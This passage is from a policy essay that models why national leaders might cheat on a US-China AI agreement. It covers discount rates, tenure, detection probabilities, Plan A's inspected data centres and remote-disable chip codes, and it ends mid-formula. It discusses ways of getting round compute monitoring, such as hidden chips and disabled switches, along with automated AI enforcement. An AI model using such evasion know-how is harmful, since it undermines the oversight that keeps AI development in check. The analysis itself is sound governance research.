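A leader who hasn't been told of a violation can respond to the threat of a penalty only by looking harder for violations beforehand. This is a reason to hold leaders responsible for everything their governments do, because otherwise they would gain by not asking. But that responsibility can also make a leader who finds a violation more likely to cover it up, especially if he is unsure that he can end it. Gorbachev, for example, would have had to admit to years of cheating and then rely on Yazov's ministry to keep his new promise.

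Replacing the leader may not end a violation that military and scientific organisations keep going. McGillivray and Smith's leader-specific punishment gives a new leader a fresh start, which makes sense if the old leader was responsible for the violation. But when the leader changed in Moscow in 1991, many of the officials responsible for the Soviet violation stayed.

### Laboratories, ministries and local governments

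An AI agreement would face the same problem. Governments depend on AI laboratories to tell them what a model can do and how much computation it needed. Like Ovchinnikov, a laboratory's director could tell ministers that a rival country was surely ignoring the limits and that only more money could keep their own country safe, and might sincerely believe it. Ministers would have few independent experts to ask, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

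Even if China's leadership can restrain its best-known companies quickly, the provinces might be harder to control. Beijing sets policy and leaves much of the enforcement to local officials, whose promotion has long depended heavily on economic growth and investment. During the national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only after the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

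A successful AI company could matter as much to a province as a steelworks. Anhui has strongly backed the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built its development plans around data centres. Local officials might warn a favoured company before an inspection or pass on false figures about its chips. National regulators might not correct this, because they answer to the Party and government and can't easily overrule powerful officials who want a company to succeed.

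The companies have their own incentives to cheat. Their profit margins are often thin, and their compliance staff may have little power. The shopping company Pinduoduo, for example, released an app that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors. An AI laboratory could train several models, each just below the legal limit and partly on smuggled chips, and combine them into a more capable one. Its paperwork might still satisfy both the local inspector and the ministry.

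The leadership in Beijing might then be sincere and still be in violation. Foreign governments would find this hard to distinguish from a secret national programme, especially since a government that had ordered one could also blame a province. Soviet and Iraqi officials both gave such explanations. In 1991 Iraq's embassy in Vienna suggested that its scientists might have been doing nuclear work on their own initiative.

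Similar problems could arise in the United States. American states compete for data centres too, and the federal government can't dismiss a governor who ignores a violation. Intelligence agencies might also decide, as Gordon did, that a limit on AI training didn't apply to them. Secrecy would make this easier, because very few people outside the agency would know there was anything to ask about.

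China's nuclear power industry is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Its regulators are not independent of the state, but they have technical expertise, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit some civilian facilities. A similar arrangement for AI would give Beijing information about its own provinces and reassure foreigners. A leadership that wanted to comply would have reason to welcome this, provided other governments did not treat its reports of local violations as admissions of its own guilt.

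## Weighing delayed penalties against an AI breakthrough

Suppose a leader does control the laboratories and ministries well enough to decide whether they cheat on an AI agreement. In most of the earlier examples, a violation eventually brought a penalty. An AI breakthrough might instead make the violator too strong for anyone to punish, and it might help the leader stay in power. Either prospect makes cheating more attractive, even to a patient leader.

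### What an AI lead could change

The patient leader turned down the earlier fast programme only because its penalty slightly outweighed its gain. The same leader would violate the agreement if there were more than about a 6% chance that success would make the country impossible to punish.

Nuclear weapons protect a country that breaks an arms agreement from some penalties. North Korea's bomb makes an invasion very risky, but it did not stop the UN from imposing sanctions. A country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to disable its rivals' weapons or outgrow their economies, in which case sanctions would hardly matter. No country has had such a lead, so this is conjecture.

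AI could also be useful against opponents at home. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said that a president could hardly use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in internal political struggles too. He sees a very real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the Chinese Communist Party already sees AI as a way to manage social stability and strengthen the state.

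A ruler who fears a coup might value advanced AI more for keeping him in power than for any advantage over foreign rivals. Way and Weeks argued that such a ruler has less to fear from nuclear scientists than from generals. Advanced AI could reduce the threat further by doing the work of informers, censors and some soldiers, all of whom can change sides. If it cut his exit hazard from 20% a year to 5%, his chance of still being in office after six years would rise from 30% to 74%. He would also be more likely to face a delayed penalty while in office, which should make him somewhat more cautious if other countries could still punish him.

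A breakthrough could also endanger the ruler, because the officials who run the AI system might use it against him. If he doubts their loyalty, he might prefer that nobody in his country have such a system, and an international agreement would give him a reason to forbid it.

### Gan's model of an AI pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two countries to stop improving their most advanced AI. One of them starts six months ahead. Each can keep to the pause or secretly advance, and what it gets depends on what both do:

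| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These payoffs follow from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, but a country that advances alone gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Development subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and breaking out while the other pauses is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the numbers are only illustrative.

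Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race and get 1.0 each. Monitoring can change this if it reveals the violation within the response window. The other country then restarts its own programme, because a contested race is worth more to it (1.0) than continuing to wait (0.6), and the violator gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *P* is the chance that monitoring reveals the violation in time, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

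2.5 ≥ (1 − *P*) × 3.2 + *P* × 1.0.

The right side equals 3.2 − 2.2*P*, so *P* must be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter a violation that would succeed two times out of three, because the violator would lose more than twice as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding.

The amount of monitoring needed depends on the length of the window. In Gan's example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up with a paused rival, twice its original lag, because it makes most of its progress by copying the rival, and copying slows as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years.

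A shorter window requires more monitoring, and Gan assumes that neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. At the start of the pause, the countries in the example can afford enough monitoring for a 49% chance of detection within the window. After 18.9 months, that chance drops below 32%, and the agreement no longer deters cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. The agreement would also be ruled out if the country behind had as many chips as its rival, because it could then catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for monitoring at the original cost.

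The figure of 3.2 rests on the assumption that overtaking a paused rival is decisive, which Gan points out might not be true. In the paper's simulation, a country that secretly overtakes its rival can still lose the longer race, because the rival restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating then benefits the violator only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. Leaders who believed that a race would almost certainly end in catastrophe would have a strong reason not to start one, but a rival might also be too afraid to restart, which would leave the violator with little to fear.

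### Adding a leader's discount rate

The players in Gan's model are governments, and the main version does not discount later payoffs. Gan notes that discounting would make a late discovery matter less to the violator, so more monitoring would be needed. The extension below applies this to individual leaders, which Gan's paper does not do.

Let *g* be the weight a leader gives to the gain from a successful violation and *w* the weight he or she gives to the penalty for a failed one. Compared with compliance, success brings 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and failure loses 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The leader complies if

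*P* × 1.5*w* ≥ (1 − *P*) × 0.7*g*,

which means that the chance of detection must be at least

0.7*g* / (0.7*g* + 1.5*w*).

| Weight on the penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Twice the weight on the gain (*w* = 2*g*) | 19% |
| Equal (*w* = *g*) | 32% |
| Half (*w* = 0.5*g*) | 48% |
| A tenth (*w* = 0.1*g*) | 82% |

The top row describes a leader who expects to suffer the penalty before the prize could arrive. At a discount rate of 35%, a penalty that comes two years before the prize counts about twice as heavily. An impatient leader is then easier to deter than a patient one. In Gan's model, the rival restarts its programme as soon as it finds the violation, which makes it more likely that the penalty comes first. But the leader may not feel the effects until much later, since a renewed race takes time to become dangerous and governments take time to agree on sanctions.

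If the window stays at 12 months and the countries can still achieve only a 49% chance of detection, the agreement fails once *w* falls below about 0.49*g*. When the penalty comes two years after the gain, that means it fails at discount rates above about 35% a year. When the penalty comes five years after, the limit falls to about 14%. A leader with an impatience of 5% who cares nothing about life after office would exceed the 35% limit only if they expected less than about 3.3 more years in office, but would exceed the 14% limit if they expected less than about 11, as many leaders do.

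The limit also tightens as the pause goes on, because the window shrinks. With a two-year delay between gain and penalty, it falls like this:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Chance of detection the countries can afford | Highest discount rate at which the leader complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 49% | 35% |
| 6 | 10.3 | 43% | 25% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 38% | 14% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 33% | 2% |

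A leader with a discount rate of 20% would keep the agreement at first but would have reason to cheat within a year, even if nothing about the leader changed.

These calculations probably understate the risk from leaders with short horizons. They assume that such leaders will pay for as much monitoring as anyone else, but these leaders might pay for less because many of the agreement's benefits would come after they had left office.

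### Four leaders

The extension can be applied to four hypothetical leaders, two presidents and two autocrats, who differ only in how long they can expect to stay in office. Each has an impatience of 5% and a weight on life after office (φ) of 0.3. Both presidents have two years left in their current terms, and the first-term president has an even chance of re-election. The secure autocrat has an exit hazard of 5% a year, and the threatened autocrat has one of 40%. A breakthrough could come after one year or after three. If the attempt fails, the penalty comes two years after the breakthrough would have.

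| Leader | Detection needed if the breakthrough takes 1 year | Detection needed if it takes 3 years | Value today of the gain at year 3 (0.7 before discounting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-term president | 44% | 34% | 0.39 |
| Last-term president | 63% | 34% | 0.18 |
| Secure autocrat | 36% | 36% | 0.54 |
| Threatened autocrat | 44% | 40% | 0.31 |

Only the last-term president with a breakthrough one year away needs a higher chance of detection to comply than the 49% that Gan's countries can manage at the start. This president would still be in office for the gain but would have left before the penalty came. The same president would comply if φ, the concern for what happens after leaving office, were above about 0.54.

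If the breakthrough takes three years, the last-term president will have left office before either the gain or the penalty arrives, and so discounts them almost equally. The chance of detection needed to deter a violation therefore falls to 34%. The president also has little reason to start, because the later gain is worth only 0.18 today. An immediate loss of 0.2, perhaps from the risk of a scandal, would prevent the attempt even if success were certain.

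Timing matters less to the autocrats because neither has a fixed date for leaving office. The threatened autocrat is unlikely to be in power when the penalty comes, but he may also fall before the breakthrough, so he is no harder to deter than the first-term president in the one-year case.

This changes if AI could help him stay in power. Suppose he values protection from a coup at 1 on the same scale. His gain from success rises from 0.7 to 1.7, and the chance of detection needed to deter him in the one-year case rises from 44% to 65%. Even an extra value of about 0.15 would raise that chance above 49%. The secure autocrat would need an extra value of about 0.5 to reach the same level, and he needs the protection less. The first-term president would need about as little extra value as the threatened autocrat, and might hope that announcing a breakthrough would win the next election. A last-term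 president could use AI to stay in office only by defying the constitution.

A last-term president may therefore be the hardest leader to deter if AI is useful only abroad, and a threatened autocrat if it is also useful at home. However, the figures are invented and leave out some differences between regimes. Voters might punish a president who cheated, which would add to the penalty. A closed regime could probably hide a programme better, so a 44% chance of detection would be harder to achieve against an autocrat than against a president.

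Trump has a little over two years left in office, so his position is close to that of the last-term president. Xi's position looks more like that of the secure autocrat, but outsiders know little about how secure he is. If the United States and China do reach a strict agreement, a later American president might be the one to sign it. The most detailed proposal for such an agreement has the two countries reach a deal in 2029.

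### Could a covert programme succeed within one leader's time?

That proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, China and the United States would put nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other side could inspect. They would let AI advance slowly, pause it in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

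According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The largest data centres are as big as small cities, and sales records would lead investigators to most of the other chips. A government that hid the remaining 1.5% and used them as aggressively as possible would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In its scenario branch about a secret Chinese programme, the project puts the chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

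Such a programme would resemble the slow one in the earlier example. At a combined discount rate of 25%, a benefit ten years away keeps only 8% of its value, so a threatened autocrat would have little reason to start. At 5% it keeps 61%, so the main concern would be leaders who are secure or who care a lot about what happens after they are gone.

A programme could go undetected and still fail because it was too slow, so a success rate below 10% does not mean that inspectors would catch the other 90%. With Gan's payoffs and a 10% chance of success, a 5% chance of detection would deter a leader who weighs gain and penalty equally. Deterring a leader who gives the penalty only a tenth of the gain's weight would take a 47% chance of detection.

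The estimates also rest on a deliberate assumption that the American government makes only good decisions. Less competent enforcement would leave more chips hidden. A leader also acts on his beliefs about the odds, and these may be as unrealistic as Gaddafi's expectations of his bomb programme. Officials who wanted money for a secret AI programme would have an incentive to promise quick results.

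One reader of the project's blog objected that China could gain from signing and cheating even if its secret programme failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. This is a good explanation of why China might sign, but a weaker one of why it would cheat. China would also get the slowdown by complying, and could lose it if a secret programme were discovered.

A more serious difficulty is that better algorithms could make a small number of hidden chips enough to run superintelligence. In the discussion of the project's announcement, a commenter asked how a deal could survive once both governments knew of an algorithm that let each of them do this secretly. Plan A includes measures to slow the search for better algorithms, but nobody can rule out such a discovery. A programme that would otherwise have taken a decade might then fit into one presidential term.

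### When a violation takes only weeks

A government might also cheat with chips it had already declared. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) objects that the plan would hold back software while the world's stock of chips grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project's own estimate is that ten times the computing power makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. At that rate, by the essay's calculation, a burst that would last a year today would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

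This is consistent with the estimate of more than a decade, which assumes that 1.5% of existing chips are hidden from the start. A government that seized its declared data centres would have far more computing power, but it would have to deceive or expel the inspectors there.

At that speed, a leader's tenure would hardly matter. Even the threatened autocrat has only about a 1.5% chance of losing office in any two weeks, and a last-term president with a month left could still cheat and see the result. Discounting would also barely affect a penalty that came within those two weeks. The decision would depend almost entirely on whether the other side noticed in time and was willing to act.

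Plan A would let each side destroy the other's chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return, and the Americans might already have copied their results elsewhere. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

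The time horizon of the leader who has to punish a violation therefore also matters. Destroying the data centres would cause an immediate economic disaster in exchange for greater safety later, which is the kind of choice that a present-biased leader gets wrong. As Forethought notes, presidents also change, and the one who has to carry out the threat may never have believed in it. A leader thinking of cheating might wait for such a president to take office.

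Forethought's timings depend on the disputed assumption that AI could improve itself very quickly once it had enough chips. If experiments or other bottlenecks slowed it down, the breakthrough might take years, and the leader's expected tenure would matter again.

### RAND's model of the race

A model from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, shows when two governments would want to race in the first place. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that develops it first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared cost *c*. A country at the baseline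 pace has a chance *x*, less than one half, of beating one that accelerates. Each country accelerates whatever the other does if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The left side is then 16. If *c* is 10, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is 20, each prefers the baseline pace if it expects the other to choose it too, but both would still accelerate if they distrusted each other.

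A leader's discount rate does not affect this condition if the prize and the harm both arrive with AGI, because it shrinks both sides by the same proportion. The discount rate matters if the harm comes later. A leader who gave the later harm half the prize's weight would treat a harm of 20 as 10, and would accelerate even if the other country did not.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. In each round there is a chance *p* that AGI does not arrive, and the countries then collect a smaller interim return. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, both can keep to the baseline when

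[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is the interim return when both choose the baseline and *F* is the return from accelerating alone. With a cost of 10, the second bracket equals 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, *C* must exceed *F* by about 0.67. If the chance is 50%, *C* must exceed *F* by 6. Cooperation is therefore harder when a breakthrough looks close.

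A leader who expects to be out of power before AGI arrives would care mostly about the returns before then. Such a leader would have little reason to race if steady development brought more growth and fewer accidents, but might race if acceleration brought quick profits or military advantages.

The model is little help in predicting which leaders would break a treaty. Its players are countries with identical payoffs and full information, and they choose their pace openly and without making any commitments. In the model, AGI is also certain to arrive. The model is mainly useful here for distinguishing acceleration driven by the size of the prize from acceleration driven by distrust of the other side, which would look the same from outside.

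### What happens when people play the game

Simulation games study these decisions with human players instead of equations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. The paper stresses how destabilising AI races can be and how important international cooperation is.

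Because companies are also players, the games can reveal conflicts that a model of two governments omits. But they can't show how often real leaders would cheat. The players risked neither prison nor a coup, and they knew the game would end within hours, which encourages cheating near the end, as a known last round does in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The organisers' rules also determined how easy cheating was and how much an AI lead was worth.

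Elections can also upset an agreement, because a new president may see no reason to honour a predecessor's deal. Barack Obama's government negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and Donald Trump took the United States out of it in 2018. Because he did so openly, this was a withdrawal and not a violation. But a leader who expects the other side's next president to abandon an agreement has less to lose by cheating on it now.

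According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own analysis finds about a 48% chance that Plan A's agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. That is about 6.5% a year if the risk is constant and every failure is a complete collapse. A violator loses the agreement only if it would otherwise have survived, so this risk adds to the rate at which a leader discounts the penalty. In the extension of Gan's model, with a penalty five years after the gain, this lowers the highest discount rate at which the leader would comply from about 14% to about 8%.

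## Penalties that arrive while the leader still cares

If leaders discount late penalties heavily, the drafters of an agreement can try to make penalties arrive sooner. In the fast programme described earlier, a violation brought a gain of 100 at year 2 and a penalty of 130 at year 6. The impatient leader, with a combined discount rate of 25%, valued the gain at 60.7 and the penalty at only 29.0, and so cheated. If the same penalty came at year 3, the leader would value it at 130 × e^(−0.25 × 3) = 61.4 and would narrowly comply. A penalty at year 6 would have to be about 272 to deter the same leader.

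The choice depends on how long the penalty comes after the gain. A penalty *L* deters a leader with discount rate *r* from taking a gain *G* if the wait is shorter than

ln(*L* / *G*) / *r*.

| Combined discount rate | Longest wait with a penalty of 130 | Longest wait with a penalty of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2 years | 19 years |
| 25% | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 45% | 7 months | 2.1 years |

The bottom row could describe an autocrat with a 40% yearly chance of losing office. Even a small delay can change a leader's decision. If the year-3 penalty came another three weeks later, the leader in the middle row would cheat again.

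### Faster detection and response

Finding violations sooner is only part of the answer, because governments often take years to respond to them, as the United States did with Russia's banned missile. In an AI pause, even a short delay could matter. In Gan's example, monitoring deters cheating for the first 18.9 months if the other country can restart its own programme as soon as it finds a violation. That falls to 14.8 months if restarting takes one month, and to 10.9 if it takes two. A fixed deadline for detection would also become outdated. Inspectors who found a secret programme after ten months would meet a one-year standard, but they would be too late if the programme had begun a year into the pause.

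In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues for publishing research logs from declared data centres as the work happens. If auditors came once a month, a company could do forbidden work between visits or pass it off as harmless safety research. Live logs would give rival companies and foreign governments a chance to notice such work at once, though the logs would not cover undeclared sites.

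A faster penalty matters more to the leader, and with AI it also lowers the chance that the violation succeeds. It does little to deter secure leaders from slow programmes. In the earlier example of a slow programme, moving the penalty of 40 from year 3 to year 1 would raise the patient leader's total costs only from 54.4 to 58.1, still well below the gain of 67.0. A faster penalty also fails to deter if it still arrives after a leader's fixed term ends. For an American programme that began this month, the penalty would have to arrive by January 2029, while Trump is still in office.

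### Penalties that need no new vote

Governments can save time by agreeing on the penalty before anyone cheats. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came with a "snapback" provision. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran's supporters on the Council could not prevent this with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

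But Iran had been openly exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, after the United States withdrew. An automatic penalty can still be delayed for years if nobody triggers it. Russia and China also refused to recognise the renewed sanctions, so a leader with powerful protectors might have little to fear even from a penalty that needs no vote.

Halac and Yared's *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Self-Enforcement* offers a theoretical case for making such penalties severe. It models a government that is biased towards present spending and can be punished for breaking a budget rule only in ways that people would actually carry out. The best rule in this model is a fixed limit on the deficit, with the worst such punishment for exceeding it. A limit on computing power looks similar, except that governments publish their deficits, while inspectors would have to infer a secret training run from clues.

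### Forfeiting computing power

Under Plan A, the parties would forfeit computing power if the deal broke down, by destroying the data centres built since it began. Rodriguez and Cox list this form of reversibility among the plan's four principles.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to make penalties arrive while the leader still cares. New chips could need a regular code from the rival country and stop working if the codes stopped. The plan also puts the new data centres abroad, so that the rival could seize them if someone found a way round the codes. He expects the staff would wreck their own chips before letting that happen, so neither side would end up with them.

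Cutting off the codes would impose the loss within days instead of years. It would also reduce the gain, because the violator needs the chips to finish the work. It would fail against a leader who had enough hidden chips to carry on, or who had secretly disabled the switches, a possibility Forethought raises.

The arrangement also works only if the rival is willing to suffer the same loss. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Each would also keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to their shares of computing power before the deal, which were 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If each destroyed the other's data centres, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. A Chinese leader would therefore have good reason not to punish an American violation,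 and an American president might count on that.

Kokotajlo replies that the heavy losses are deliberate, since governments could otherwise threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. He accepts that rivals might hold back if a violator's superintelligence seemed likely to be safe. He thinks the world would still be better off than in a race today, because it would have had several years to study the risks. This is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, but it leaves the deterrent weak, because a leader who wants to cheat may only need to keep the other side unsure for a few days.

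Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance to correct a mistake. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision procedures, so it doesn't yet settle who would decide even while humans remain in charge.

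### What false alarms do to automatic penalties

In Gan's model, every finding of a violation is correct. Real monitoring would make mistakes, and when violations are rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of accusations false. Suppose a government cheats in 2% of years, and monitoring catches half of that cheating but raises a false alarm in 1% of honest years. Almost half of all alarms would be false.

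False alarms also weaken deterrence, because complying no longer fully protects a leader from the penalty. If a government that cheats has a 50% chance of suffering a penalty of 100 and one that complies has a 10% chance, cheating adds only 40 to the expected penalty, rather than the 50 it would add without false alarms.

This objection is strong against automatic bombing but much weaker against automatic suspension. If codes stopped for a week while inspectors checked an alarm, an innocent country would lose a week of computing and then carry on. Drafters could therefore make the reversible penalties automatic and leave the irreversible ones to a human decision. The suspension would have to begin before the inquiry, or a violator could finish the work while the inquiry was under way.

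### Personal liability

Unlike most penalties, which fall on a country, prison punishes an individual and can do so even after that person leaves office. Scher proposes that world leaders publicly declare covert AI development a serious offence "even if directed by a superior". He expects that penalties could include prison. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

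Liability makes it riskier for officials to obey, so a leader may struggle to staff a covert programme or keep it secret. As a precedent for the declaration, Scher cites a 1973 order from CIA director James Schlesinger telling all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The agency's illegal shellfish toxin still stayed in its vault until 1975. Liability would probably work worst in personalist regimes, where officials have more to fear from the ruler than from a foreign or future court. It would also matter less if AI systems did most of the research, since they can't be imprisoned.

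Personal liability can deter a leader even when φ is low, because a leader who cares little about the country after leaving office still cares about spending those years in prison. Suppose the impatient leader's 25% rate consists of 5% impatience and 20% exit hazard, and the leader would face a personal penalty at year 6, whether or not still in office. The leader would discount that penalty only for impatience, giving it 74% of its full weight. A personal penalty of 43 would then be enough to deter the fast programme, although the country's penalty of 130 was not.

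Courts can rarely try a leader who is still in power. If the penalty applied only after he left office, its weight would be 52%. A leader who cancelled elections and cut his exit hazard from 20% to 5% would reduce that weight to 19%. So liability gives a guilty leader a reason to stay in office, because staying protects him from it. Leader-specific punishment has the opposite effect, because foreign governments restore cooperation once the leader goes.

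An offer of exile may not solve this, as Charles Taylor's case illustrates. Taylor gave up Liberia's presidency in 2003 and went to Nigeria, although a UN-backed court had indicted him for war crimes. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and the court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. A ruler who has broken an AI agreement might therefore distrust a promise of safe retirement.

The objection is much weaker if only officials below the head of government are liable. They would still have a reason to refuse to take part in a violation, and the ruler would face no new danger from leaving office. An agreement could also protect a new leader who inherits a violation and reports it within a few months. Gorbachev had no such protection when he inherited an illegal biological weapons programme.

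### Benefits that stop at once

Drafters can also give a violator something to lose straight away by paying the benefits of an agreement in instalments. A single payment at signing, however large, would not deter a violation, because the leader would keep it either way. Suppose instead that a party receives 25 a year for as long as it complies, and the payments stop when the others discover the fast programme at year 3. If the payments would otherwise have continued indefinitely, losing them costs the impatient leader 47.2 in today's terms. Together with the year-6 penalty of 29.0, that loss outweighs the gain of 60.7, and it would do so even if the payments were only 17 a year.

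The loss of fuel aid in 2002 penalized North Korea quickly, almost four years before UN sanctions did. But once the benefits had gone, it had less to lose by breaking the rest of the agreement, and it restarted its reactor.

The benefits of an AI agreement could include safety research. In Gan's example, a pause lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both countries do matched safety research that each can verify. The research makes cooperation more valuable and breaking out less tempting.

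Plan A would also limit the growth of computing power and robots and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. If the dividend depended on the deal, voters would notice losing it much sooner than they would notice damage to their country's reputation. An autocrat would have less to fear from voters. To deter a personalist ruler, the benefits might have to go to the officers and officials who keep him in power, and other governments might find such payments hard to defend.

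### Binding successors and later selves

A government can have a present bias even if nobody in it is impatient. In Harstad and Kessler's model of environmental treaties, parties take turns in office, and a party values public money more while it decides how to spend it. A sacrifice today comes out of its own budget, while a sacrifice in five years may come out of its opponents'. The government therefore multiplies everything in the future by

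β = 1 − (1 − *s*) × Δ / *b*,

where *s* is the chance that the party holds power in any later period, Δ is the extra value of money to whoever governs, and *b* measures the benefit of polluting as much as the country would like. If Δ is half of *b*, a party with an even chance of governing later has a β of 0.75. A ruling party with a 95% chance has a β of 0.975, so it has hardly any present bias of this kind.

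Such a government's discount rate declines with delay, as in the quasi-hyperbolic model of individuals. It therefore wants future governments, including itself if it stays in power, to make sacrifices. It knows that each of them will want to postpone the sacrifice again, but it can use a treaty to commit them all to making it.

Harstad and Kessler calculate that a present-biased government would agree, in a treaty with a fixed duty, to exceed what it would do anyway by a proportion of up to 2(1 − β) / β, even if its membership changed nobody else's behaviour. That is about 67% when β is 0.75 and 5% when β is 0.975. A government with no present bias would agree to nothing extra. Harstad and Kessler think this helps explain agreements such as the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, which has grown from 23 members to 172 although its duties do not increase as countries join.

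A domestic law would bind successors less well than a treaty, because a new government could set aside the punishment for breaking the law and promise to do better. Under a treaty, the government would also have to persuade the other members.

The argument is less promising for a demanding worldwide AI agreement. When members must do everything that would benefit the group, the model allows a stable group of at most

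2 + √[1 + (1 − β²) / *e*²]

countries, where *e* is the harm a country's pollution does to each other country, relative to the harm at home. With β at 0.75, eight countries can join if *e* is 0.1, but only three if *e* is 1. In fact the limit is three for any β when *e* is 1, as it is for climate change. A disaster with superintelligence would probably also harm every country about equally. The United States and China could still start with two members, but a stronger wish to bind successors would not bring in many more.

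Present bias that is too strong also makes members more likely to break such a treaty, because retaliation comes later. Members comply only if β is above 1/*d* − 1, where *d* is the weight of the next period. If a period lasts one year, a government that discounts at 25% a year needs a β above 0.28. If a period lasts three years, the threshold is above 1, so no β is high enough.

Governments join more readily when their duties begin some time after signing, because immediate duties would burden the government that signs. Drafters should consider delaying the duties but not the penalties. With AI, a long delay would be dangerous because each government could use it to race ahead before the limits applied. A secure autocrat would also gain little from binding successors, though he might still want to restrain himself if he knew he gave in to immediate temptations.

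### Would strict penalties put governments off?

In Harstad and Kessler's account, governments sign partly because others will bear the burden. But in a trade experiment by Hafner-Burton and colleagues, American policy elites were more reluctant to sign when their own country was likely to default, whether or not a formal mechanism would punish the default. The researchers had reminded all participants that a default could harm the country's credibility, and this may have worried the participants more than formal punishment did.

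A repeated game illustrates why patience could add to this reluctance. Suppose the game uses Axelrod's scores and staying out of an agreement is worth 2 a round. A country that joins, defaults in the third round and then faces permanent retaliation gets 3, 3, 5 and then 1 in every later round. For an impatient country, which gives each round half the weight of the one before, joining is worth 6.0 and staying out 4.0. For a patient country, which gives each round 90% of the weight of the one before, joining is worth 17.0 and staying out 20.0. Only the impatient country therefore gains by joining an agreement it will break.

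Since the punishment mechanism made so little difference in the experiment, an AI agreement with prompt penalties might lose few signatories. But the experiment is a weak guide to penalties as harsh as Plan A's, because the mechanism it described took away only some of a trade agreement's benefits. The researchers had first tried stronger versions on several trade officials, who thought automatic enforcement and additional financial penalties were implausible in any foreseeable trade law.

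### A leader who expects a decisive advantage

Every penalty discussed so far works only if someone can still impose it. If the penalty came at year 3, the impatient leader would go back to cheating if there were more than about a 1% chance that success would make the country impossible to punish. Even if the penalty came at the same time as the gain, a chance above 23% would be enough.

Only measures that act before the programme succeeds are useful against such a leader. Switching off the chips works because it stops the leader from finishing, whereas a prison sentence or a trade embargo would come too late. This is also why a hidden programme that needs very few chips would be so hard to deter.

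The danger of the technology itself could also restrain a leader, because a catastrophe might arrive together with the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives when a front-runner would prefer a moratorium to racing while its rival holds back. Set the value of reaching superintelligence first and safely at 1, the value of losing to the rival at 1 − *W*, and the value of a catastrophe at −*C*. The front-runner prefers the moratorium if

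*C* ≥ *W* × (1 − *P* / *P*ᵣ) / *k* − 1,

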